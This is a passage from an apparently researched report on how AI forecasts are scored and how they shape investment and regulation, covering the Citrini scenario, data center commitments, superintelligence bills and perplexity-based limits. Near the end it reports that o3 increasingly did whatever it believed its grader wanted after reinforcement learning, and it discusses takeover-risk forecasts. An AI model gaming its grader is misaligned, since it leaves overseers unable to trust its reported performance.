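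Bolder forecasts can't be judged yet. Karger and colleagues report Amodei's 2025 suggestion that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Because Amodei said "could", low unemployment in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove the forecast wrong, and because he gave no probability, it can't have a Brier score. Metaculus's median forecast will be easier to check. It has American employment up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. We will learn little from the 2027 result, since one forecaster describes reaching that number by going slightly below the existing trend.

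### Whether any conception forecast better

No known study has compared the accuracy of forecasters who hold different conceptions of AI. Epoch AI's survey comes closest. It compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Because the survey grouped people by timeline rather than by conception of AI, this is only weak evidence that outlook affects accuracy less than one might think.

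A proper comparison would need far more resolved questions. Suppose the average Brier scores of people with the tool conception and people with the agent conception differ by 0.05, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap would be twice its standard error only with (2 × 0.3 / 0.05)² = 144 independent questions. So far, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament have resolved, and many of them aren't about AI. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so ten questions about benchmarks may give only as much information as two or three independent questions.

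The record so far partly supports each conception. Someone who thought of AI as a tool in 2022 might have expected companies to change slowly, which is roughly what happened to employment. The same person might also have expected mathematicians to remain in charge of finding proofs, and that forecast did badly. Someone who thought of AI as an agent would have been better prepared for systems that work alone for a day, but might have expected them to replace office workers sooner.

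The new proofs fit the view of AI as an optimizer better than the view of language models as parrots. But hardly anyone had used the optimizer view to predict a date beforehand, so we can't count this fit as a successful forecast.

The errors may also have had little to do with how people thought of AI. Todd attributes them to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a result between the two possibilities. Todd also failed to appreciate that on many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People could make both mistakes whether they thought of AI as a tool or as an agent.

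### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Most people who have forecast the chance of AI takeover by 2100 will die before that year. If takeover happens, nobody may be able to score the forecasts. If it doesn't, a forecast of 5% will get a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 0.1% will get almost zero, a difference so small that one ordinary question could outweigh it.

Shorter deadlines help only a little in judging between forecasts. Suppose one person gives takeover a 20% chance every year and another gives it 1%. A year without takeover is only 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.24 times as likely if the second person is right as if the first is. After ten such years the ratio would be 8.4, which is fairly strong evidence but would come too late for most decisions.

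In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Trusting the best short-term forecasters therefore wouldn't clearly favor either high or low estimates of that risk.

Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Paul Christiano's view that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and a call to pause development until alignment and security are much better. If companies paused and no takeover followed, a scorer couldn't tell whether Christiano had been wrong or the pause had prevented it.

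Lifland and colleagues avoid part of this problem by forecasting what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down much. A substantial deliberate slowdown would void the forecast rather than refute it. This is fair to the forecaster, but it leaves even fewer forecasts to score, and Sarma and colleagues already count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question has a deadline and a clear test, but the answer will depend on what Bostrom takes AGI to be.

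## How to trace a forecast's effect on investment

A forecast can change what people do long before anyone can check whether it was right. Sociologists use the term performativity for a forecast's power to affect the outcome it describes. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's response makes it more accurate. For example, investors who believe that AI will soon do most office work may bring that day closer by funding the research. A forecast is self-defeating if the response makes it less accurate. If investors all expect a shortage of data centers, they may build so many that no shortage occurs.

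Moore's Law is a well-documented example. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Sarma and colleagues recount how chipmakers turned this observation into a target. The American industry association used it as the baseline for its planning documents. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up that pace.

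A forecast's accuracy doesn't reveal whether it influenced events. Suppose companies would build 10 gigawatts of data centers if nobody published a forecast, and every gigawatt in a widely believed forecast leads them to build half a gigawatt more (all figures are illustrative):

gigawatts built = 10 + 0.5 × gigawatts forecast

A forecast of 20 gigawatts comes exactly true, although companies would have built only half of that without it. A forecast of 30 gigawatts leads companies to build 25, so it is wrong but has a larger effect. If each forecast gigawatt instead discourages companies from building half a gigawatt, because they fear a glut, a forecast of 10 gigawatts leads them to build only 5.

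### Promises, requirements and fictional expectations

The sociology of expectations, which Vicsek applied to forecasts about jobs, developed partly from research on how scientists win funding. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, credits Harro van Lente with one of its central ideas, the "promise-requirement cycle". Funders who accept a promise give researchers time to produce results, but the promise eventually becomes a requirement to deliver something. The result can fall far short of the promise, as long as it persuades funders to fund another cycle. For example, a company that promised human-level AI might satisfy its funders with a chatbot that sells well.

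Van Lente returned to the subject in 2006 in an influential paper with Mads Borup, Nik Brown and Kornelia Konrad. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) summarizes their argument that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which then make success more likely. This can happen even if the promise had little evidence behind it.

In *How Fictional Expectations Drive the Dynamics of Economic Developments* (2015), the sociologist Jens Beckert applies a similar idea to the whole economy. He calls investors' expectations "fictional" because nobody can check them in advance, though they may prove true. Investors therefore act as if the future will turn out the way they imagine. Beckert adds that a new technology needs a credible story to attract its first money. Without that money, nobody finds out whether the story was right, so a pessimistic forecast that scares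 investors away may never be tested.

Beckert's own example shows how hard it is to judge such stories. In November 2011, with gold at about $1,700 an ounce, the investor Jim Rogers predicted that it would reach $2,000 and perhaps $2,400. HSBC forecast an average of $2,025 for 2012. Gold declined instead, and Beckert counts both predictions as wrong. HSBC's was wrong, but Rogers gave no date and allowed for large falls along the way. In February 2026 gold was at $5,230, according to CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors*.

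### From a public claim to a signed contract

A forecast can affect investment only if somebody first sees a market in it, and the market they see depends on how they conceive of AI. An employer might pay a worker $100,000 a year and spend $2,000 a year on that worker's software. An investor who thinks of AI as a tool will mostly look at the software budget, while one who expects an agent that can do the job alone will look at the salary, which is 50 times as large.

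The claim then has to attract attention. Audétat describes a study by Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered high-temperature superconductors in the late 1980s. The physicists were short of money, and Felt found that press coverage "could be turned into valuable negotiation capital" when they competed for funds. Policymakers could also use the coverage to justify their choices. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and competition with Japan, while Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers mostly reported technical details, even though a laboratory in Zurich had made an important discovery.

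Once investment starts to shift, other people adjust to it. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026), Vertesi, boyd and colleagues describe how entrepreneurs, academics and civil society groups recast their work as AI in 2023 to get funding. Funders also changed their plans because they feared being left behind. Each side could then cite the other's behavior as evidence that AI was the future.

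The last step is a commitment that is expensive to reverse. Suppose a company decides to build a $10 billion data center because it expects to earn $12 billion from it. After the company has spent $4 billion, finishing will cost another $6 billion, while canceling will cost $2 billion in penalties. Finishing is now the better choice if the company expects to earn more than $4 billion. Its forecast can drop from $12 billion to $5 billion without stopping the project, so construction may continue long after the people paying for it have lost confidence.

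### Five questions for testing a case

It is easy to tell this story about any boom. To test whether a particular forecast changed a particular investment, a researcher can ask five questions:

| Question | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **When did the forecast appear?** | A dated text from before the decision | A view that somebody recalls afterwards |
| **Did investors use it?** | Board papers or loan documents that rely on it | Many people read it |
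| **What did they decide?** | A signed contract, a canceled project or a sale of shares | A general rise in enthusiasm |
| **What else could explain the decision?** | The effect also appears where the rival cause was absent | No other cause comes to mind |
| **What would have happened without it?** | Similar investors who never saw the forecast acted differently | Things changed after it appeared |

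A forecast can pass the first three tests even if it didn't come from a forecaster. Audétat recounts that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic war, which encouraged him to continue his work. Wells himself had said in 1924 that atomic technology might be centuries away.

For share prices, researchers usually address the last two questions with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with a benchmark, such as the whole market, and subtract that from what it did around the event:

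abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × benchmark return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the benchmark doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share follows the benchmark. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 falls 9% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −9% + 1.2% = −7.8%. The calculation removes the effect of the market's movement, but not the effect of other news about the company.

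### Citrini's scenario and the fall of February 23

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, co-written with Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028 in which AI agents have replaced a large share of office workers, who then spend less. In the story, unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

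The next day, the S&P 500 fell by 1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Many of the companies in Citrini's story fell much further. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13% (Small, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

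The answers to the first three questions suggest that the essay influenced investors. It has a known publication date, people sold shares the day after, and professional investors were reading it, since the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal that week. The timing within the day fits this less well. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, notes that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose, although the essay had been out since Sunday.

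The fall had at least three other possible causes, one of which was President Trump's plan to raise global tariffs to 15%. WTOP listed the plan ahead of AI as a reason for the fall, while an analyst quoted by CBS News put AI first. The San Francisco Fed's *Market Reactions to Tariff Announcements* (2025) found that an earlier tariff announcement had hurt financial companies more than usual but left technology companies relatively shielded. Tariffs may therefore explain part of the general fall, but they don't explain the collapse in software shares well.

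Investors were also already selling. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on February 12, ten days before the essay, as investors looked for companies that AI might harm. That was a bigger drop than the one people blamed on Citrini. Other forecasts may have contributed to it, because an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer warning office workers about their jobs had appeared early that month. Fortune (2026) reports that it reached 85 million views.

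The third was news about what AI could already do. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) studied Anthropic's announcements that its AI could modernize old business software, such as programs written in COBOL. Shares in eight companies that sell services for such systems, including IBM, fell by an average of 6.4% relative to seven other technology firms in the three trading days around February 24. Gong links this fall to investors' changing beliefs about AI's abilities. But those three days include February 23, so the fall in IBM's shares could reflect either Anthropic's announcements or Citrini's essay. The comparison firms also included software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which the same fears may have hurt.

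When share prices move after a forecast is published, product news is a common alternative explanation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the shares most exposed to AI tend to outperform the least exposed ones around major model releases. Anyone who credits a forecast with moving prices should check which models came out that week.

Citrini's essay probably hurt some of the companies it named. A better test would compare their share prices, minute by minute, with those of similar companies it didn't mention. The comparison companies should be ones that fell by about the same amount on February 12, because Citrini may have picked companies that investors already considered vulnerable. There is much less evidence that the essay caused the fall in the whole market, and no known evidence that it led any company to build or cancel anything.

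Studying a longer period avoids some of the problems of studying a single day. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) matched American share returns with 7,787 articles on AI risk from The Wall Street Journal between 2016 and 2025. It found that investors' response depended on the type of risk. The study can't isolate the effect of forecasts about jobs, though, because it groups them with inequality, resource use and environmental damage, which may affect companies in opposite ways.

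### The data center boom

Share prices are only indirectly related to investment in building things, such as data centers. Sarma and colleagues write that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

The companies that spend the most often make the boldest predictions too, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions, even though it could be treated as a forecast by people with a lot to lose. Sarma and colleagues add that a company might spend because it would be too risky to let a rival get ahead, or because it has few other attractive uses for so much cash.

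*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. In 2025, Anthropic had predicted that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. To determine whether the forecast influenced the commitments, a researcher would need the date of each contract and the documents that Anthropic and its suppliers relied on when they signed.

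The main alternative explanation for the investment is revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the 2026 rate, so current sales can't justify them without expected growth.

That expectation needn't involve AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that the commitments are spread evenly over ten years, or about $90 billion a year, and that Anthropic can spend 60% of its revenue on them. It would then need annual revenue of about $149 billion, or 2.2 times the present rate. It would get there in about six months if revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47%, and in about two years at 10% a quarter. An accountant who thinks of AI as a popular tool could approve the contracts on that basis. Anthropic also blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing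 contracts, which is an ordinary reason to sign longer ones.

The fall in AI shares that November is also hard to connect to forecasts about AI itself. The Nasdaq Composite dropped by 5.5% on November 5, three days after Anthropic disclosed its slower growth. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. None of these worries depends on what AI is or when AGI will arrive, and someone who expects AGI in 2028 could still sell shares in a company that might run out of money in 2027.

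If expectations were driving the boom, a lasting loss of confidence should reduce new contracts first. Construction already under contract would slow much later, because stopping it is expensive.

High AI share prices may reflect investors' fears rather than their hopes. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI takes your job, and a share will be worth $200 if it does and $90 if it doesn't. On average, the share is worth 0.1 × $200 + 0.9 × $90 = $101, but you might pay $110 because the $200 would arrive just when your salary stopped. Gloomy job forecasts could therefore raise AI companies' share prices and make it cheaper for them to raise money. The model shows that this effect is possible but doesn't measure how much it contributes to actual share prices.

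### An experiment with forecasts about jobs

Researchers can randomly assign forecasts to people, though not to whole industries. Aoki, Park and colleagues did this in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (2025), a study for the Bank for International Settlements. In May and June 2024, they surveyed full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in Japan and the United States. Some read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and others read that it could replace 47%. The analysis covers 1,726 people in Japan and 2,399 in the United States.

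The higher figure comes from Frey and Osborne's estimate of jobs at high risk of automation. Aoki and colleagues changed "exposed" to "replaced" to make the statement clearer, and left out the source and the date. Participants therefore read a stronger claim than the original research supports, as newspaper readers often do.

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept the same ten-year estimate of jobs replaced** | 59% | 46% |
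| **Change in that estimate for each point between it and the figure they read** | 0.11 points | 0.07 points |
| **Wanted to use AI at work, after reading 14%** | 70% | 63% |
| **Wanted to use AI at work, after reading 47%** | 75% | 63% |
| **Average effect on expected growth in national private investment** | Not significant | Not significant |

The forecasts changed people's beliefs only slightly. The two figures were 33 points apart, which would move the groups' average estimates apart by about 3.6 points in Japan (33 × 0.11) and 2.3 points in the United States.

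In Japan, people who came to expect more job replacement also became more willing to use AI at work. This could make the forecast self-fulfilling, since employers can replace more work once their staff use AI. Aoki and colleagues suggest that workers in Japan, where fewer people already used AI, may have seen learning to use it as protection. In the United States, higher estimates of job replacement did not make people more willing to use AI. They did make people expect less demand for their own jobs in the coming year, although this result was only weakly significant.

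Some groups differed from the average result for investment. American graduates who expected more replacement predicted lower private investment over the following year, while less educated Americans tended to predict higher investment over the longer term. Aoki and colleagues compared many groups over several periods, so a few differences could appear by chance.

The estimates are also imprecise because the two texts changed beliefs so little. To estimate a belief's effect, the researchers essentially divide the difference in people's answers by the difference in their beliefs, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unreliable result. A common check, the first-stage F-statistic, was between 5.5 and 9.5 for the results on using AI, below the usual minimum of 10. The participants were also employees who stated their intentions and guessed what the economy would do, and none of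 them invested any money in the experiment.

### Company leaders' essays and "deep hype"

Other researchers study the forecasts themselves. Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett nevertheless finds the same four moves in both. The writers deny being prophets but then predict the future. They present AGI as the next stage of history, fit the risks they admit into a hopeful story, and imply that their own companies are indispensable to a good outcome.

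Barkett argues that the similarity comes partly from the position the two companies share, because competitors would normally want to sound different. This is plausible, but two essays are a small sample, and Barkett accepts that imitation or shared market pressures may have contributed. It would help to know whether the heads of small AI companies or biotechnology companies write the same way. Barkett also acknowledges that the method can't show whether anybody invested because of the essays.

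In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) suggests why such forecasts might keep attracting money. Ordinary hype leads to disappointment when the product fails to appear, but "deep hype" concerns a future so distant and vaguely defined that investors can't check the promise, and promoters can adjust it after each setback. Such promises are likely to appeal to venture capitalists, who make a few risky bets in the hope of enormous returns.

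The argument is theoretical and doesn't test whether vaguer promises raise more money. It also fits forecasts that are hard to check, such as "Civilization will be transformed", much better than forecasts like *AI 2027*, which gave dates and figures that its writers have since graded. AI companies also have revenue that investors can examine every quarter.

### Whether the forecast or the money came first

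A skeptic could accept all of this and still object that the research mostly shows that forecasts accompany investment, not that they cause it. Part of the problem is which cases researchers study. Suppose a historian looks at 20 technologies that attracted a boom and finds bold promises before every boom. If promoters made equally bold promises about 200 other technologies that attracted little money, then only 20 of the 220 promised technologies, or 9%, had a boom. The promises may have been necessary, but they weren't enough. Audétat thinks that ventures that fail to deliver probably far outnumber those that reach the market.

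Audétat also lists cases that don't fit the promise-requirement cycle. Some projects produced results and still lost their funding, because venture capitalists weren't interested or the results threatened established businesses. Others kept their funding for years without producing any. Audétat concludes that finance is "to some extent the master of the game". A theory that can explain both outcomes afterwards also needs to predict which one will happen.

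Vertesi and colleagues explain AI investment more by money and power than by forecasts. In their account, technology investors had plenty of cash by 2022 and were looking for somewhere to put it after cryptocurrency and the metaverse had disappointed them. ChatGPT then gave them a place to invest it. If that is right, forecasts about AI may have influenced where the money went more than how much of it there was. Vertesi and colleagues also regard the question of what AI is as a distraction, because the vagueness of the term helps companies and keeps critics busy with definitions. But the vagueness could help companies only if investors respond to what they think AI is, so an explanation based on money and power is compatible with one based on conceptions of AI.

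The strongest evidence that researchers use forecasts to raise money is their own testimony. Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 for *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds, although they also worried that hype would lead people to expect or fear too much. Their answers show that they thought exaggeration worked, but not that funders would have refused a more modest proposal.

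Galanos also found that funders influenced the field. The field began in 1955 with the hope of building machines that think like people. The governments and companies that paid for later research mostly wanted industrial or military applications, and over several decades AI came to mean something narrower and more practical. In this report's terms, funding helped move the field from the mimicry conception toward the tool conception. Some of the specialists also adjusted their research proposals to match government priorities.

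This makes it harder to infer someone's conception of AI from their funding proposal or pitch to investors. If an applicant calls AI a tool because the funder wants tools, the text reflects the funder's conception and perhaps not the applicant's. A researcher could check by comparing the text with what the same person wrote before the funding was available, or with what they write for colleagues who can't fund them.

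## How to trace a forecast's effect on regulation

Lawmakers who act on forecasts about AI have to write down what they are regulating. A conception of AI can enter a rule through its legal definition, which sets what the rule covers; its trigger, which sets when the rule applies; or its remedy, which sets what people must then do. These parts can rest on different conceptions. For example, a law could define AI as a tool, take effect once software outperforms human experts, and then pay for retraining as if those experts would still be in demand.

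### Legal definitions

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019), Krafft, Young and colleagues compared how policymakers and researchers define AI. They collected 40 English-language documents on AI policy and ethics from governments, companies and nonprofits, and sorted the definitions using Russell and Norvig's grid. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% compared AI with human thought or behavior.

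Unlike the policymakers, the surveyed researchers tended to favor definitions based on an ideal standard, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a goal. Of the 18 who wrote their own definition, 72% described such a standard. In a second survey, 65% of 86 researchers preferred an example of that kind. These samples are small, and the gap between policymakers and researchers is only about twice its standard error.

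As a further check, Krafft and colleagues searched the definitions for the word "human" and found it in 62% of those from policy documents and 28% of those from researchers. But this check would give the wrong result for the OECD definition they recommend, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The word appears there because people choose the objectives, and the machine needn't resemble them. Krafft and colleagues count it as an advantage that this definition treats the goals as human goals, a view close to the tool conception.

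Officials use definitions of AI to decide which systems a law covers. In the first survey, 80% of researchers agreed that automated license plate readers are a form of AI, but an earlier study had found that city employees didn't think of them as AI. If a city required an audit of all its AI, those employees might leave the plate readers out.

Krafft and colleagues also worry that comparing AI with people draws attention to hypothetical machines and away from the harm that existing ones do. They didn't test this. A test would have to check whether documents that define AI by comparison with people also devote more of their recommendations to future systems.

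The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that work out from their inputs how to produce outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, referred to "human-defined objectives", as the OECD did at the time. The final wording also covers a system that has picked up an objective nobody gave it, which is what people who see AI as an optimizer warn about. Most of the Act's duties still depend on what people use a system for, such as hiring or deciding who gets credit, which fits the conception of AI as a tool.

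A September 2026 bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is based on a very different picture of AI. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has set safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it is capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

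The comparison with human performance reflects the mimicry conception. It also sets a low bar for superintelligence, since a system only has to match people. The reference to planning is closer to the rational-agent conception, but the system only has to be capable of a takeover, whether or not takeover is its goal. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could therefore support that part of the definition out of fear that a person would use the system to seize power.

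The bill would also outlaw systems that are not yet superintelligent. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, beginning with the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

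| | EU AI Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| **What the definition looks at** | How a system turns inputs into outputs | What a system can do compared with people, or to people |
| **Whose objectives** | Anyone's, including ones nobody stated | Not part of the definition |
| **What mostly brings duties or a ban** | The use people make of it | A single listed ability |
| **Forecast inside the definition** | None | That the listed abilities could lead to superintelligence |

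Anyone who votes for the list of precursors endorses a forecast about where those abilities lead. But the list doesn't require AI to be an agent. A coding assistant that tripled researchers' productivity might "greatly accelerate" their work while people still made every decision.

Reason mainly objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. In their press release, the sponsors claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the ban would cover systems already in use. Sanders and Casar may not see this as a flaw, since they want to pause advanced development. It is a bigger problem for supporters who think they are banning only a future technology, especially because the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

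### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's reasoning that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". The order thus rejects the mimicry conception in favor of one close to the tool conception, in which people still supply the ingenuity.

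The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order left the legal definition unchanged. "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and that statute has the same core wording as the OECD definition that Krafft and colleagues recommended. The new term therefore covers even a spam filter, because it is a machine-based system that makes predictions for an objective that people chose.

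That may change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new legal definition. Only Congress could enact it. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley expects the draft to build on a speech Kratsios gave at the United Nations six days before the order, in which he argued that governments shouldn't create new international bodies that could hold back innovation. If Wiley is right, the administration's view of regulation will have shaped its definition of AI, whereas a forecast that changed the law would involve a view of AI shaping regulation.

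The new name has caused confusion. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about a single initiative. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress wouldn't adopt the new term except for models at or near superintelligence. Congress has an obvious reason to be careful, since a ban on "superintelligence" would sound like a ban on all AI to someone who had learned the word from a federal website.

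A name can affect public attitudes even if it has no legal force. People in Langer and colleagues' experiment thought "artificial intelligence" less controllable than a "computer program", but the researchers didn't test "Super Intelligence". Officials do at least use the term in everyday speech. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, correcting a reporter who had said "AI" while asking about a failure that had grounded every flight in the country.

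### Acting on observed or expected capability

A rule can take effect once a test or an incident has shown that AI can do something (an observed trigger), or as soon as somebody with the authority to decide thinks that AI soon will be able to (an expected trigger). An order that Trump signed in June 2026 prepares for rules with observed triggers. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs three departments to set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. Because the process is classified, outsiders may be unable to check what counts as dangerous in the tests.

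Anthropic's voluntary safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress, and either an observed or an expected speed-up can trigger it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much weight to give that statement. Anthropic knows more about its next models than anyone else. However, prospective shareholders also read the filing, and some will see faster progress as good news. The company could face lawsuits if it misled them, so it also has a reason to be careful.

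Observed evidence wouldn't have settled the matter either. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration five days earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A regulator with a threshold of 1.5 would have had to judge whether the true figure was above or below it.

Observed triggers also depend on forecasts because rules take time to write. Suppose officials want a rule in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. They need 18 months to prepare it, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months. They then have to start when AI can complete tasks of this length:

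starting point = 160 hours / 2^(18/*d*)

If *d* is seven months, the starting point is 27 hours, roughly METR's estimate for the best public models in November 2026. If *d* is four months, the starting point is 7 hours, and the officials are already almost eight months late. Officials who used different values of *d* would all be relying on an observed trigger and would disagree only about the trend.

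The choice of what to measure can also reflect a conception of AI:

| What triggers the rule | Example | Conception it suits |
|---|---|---|
| **What people use the system for** | The EU's list of high-risk uses | Tool |
| **Computing power used in training** | The EU's presumption that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | None in particular |
| **Success at a dangerous task** | The classified US cyber tests | Tool if a person directs the attack, rational agent if the system works alone |
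| **Speed of AI research** | Anthropic's threshold | Tool or rational agent, since both could speed up research |
| **Accuracy in predicting text** | OpenAI's proposal | Mimicry |

The EU's threshold for computing power is a kind of trigger based on expected ability, since developers know how much computing power they plan to use before anyone can test the model. It works only if computing power is a good guide to ability. A developer with a more efficient method could use fewer than 10²⁵ operations and still build a model as capable as one above the threshold.

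### Limiting models by perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

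Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss that forecasters use:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four pieces. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that a company could go below only once its safeguards were ready.

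Perplexity is a single number that a developer can estimate from scaling laws before paying for a large training run. The developer could therefore prepare safeguards in advance, without guessing when a particular dangerous ability would appear.

Perplexity fits the mimicry conception, because a model scores well by closely matching what people write. It is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, since a model could keep getting better at predicting ordinary prose, including its clichés and mistakes, without getting any better at designing a drug. To use perplexity as a limit, companies would have to find out how it relates to ability in each new generation of models.

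Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious. Under a limit on text prediction, a company could comply by no longer improving its model's predictions, yet make the model more capable by training it harder to earn high scores on tasks. The model's behavior would then come less from imitation and more from the search for reward. After this kind of training, o3 increasingly did whatever it believed its grader wanted. A limit based on the mimicry conception could therefore encourage companies to build the reward-seeking systems feared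 under the optimizer conception.

Kaplan's employer and OpenAI are competitors, so both have an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But a regulator could check the objection without trusting either company, by tracking perplexity alongside success on long tasks. If models with the same perplexity differed widely in what they could do, a limit on perplexity alone would be a poor safeguard. Companies would also have to test on the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way for their perplexity scores to be comparable.

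### Remedies for lost jobs

Retraining is a sensible answer to automation if machines take over some tasks and leave others to people, but less so if an AI agent can learn the new job as quickly as the worker can. Someone who expects such agents would probably prefer a remedy that doesn't depend on finding work, such as a guaranteed income.

The expected timeline also affects whether retraining seems worth the money. Suppose, for illustration, that a course costs $10,000 and raises a worker's pay by $3,000 a year. It pays for itself after three years and four months, so it would seem a waste of money to someone who expects machines to take the new job in two years, and a bargain to someone who expects that to take twenty.

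Schlögl, Weiss and Prainsack (2021), in *Constructing the 'Future of Work'*, examined which remedies are popular. They coded 195 English-language documents that government agencies, international organizations, think tanks and consulting firms published between 2013 and 2018. In the dominant story, technology is a prime cause of trouble in the labor market, and individuals are mainly responsible for dealing with it by learning new skills. The story varied by type of institution.

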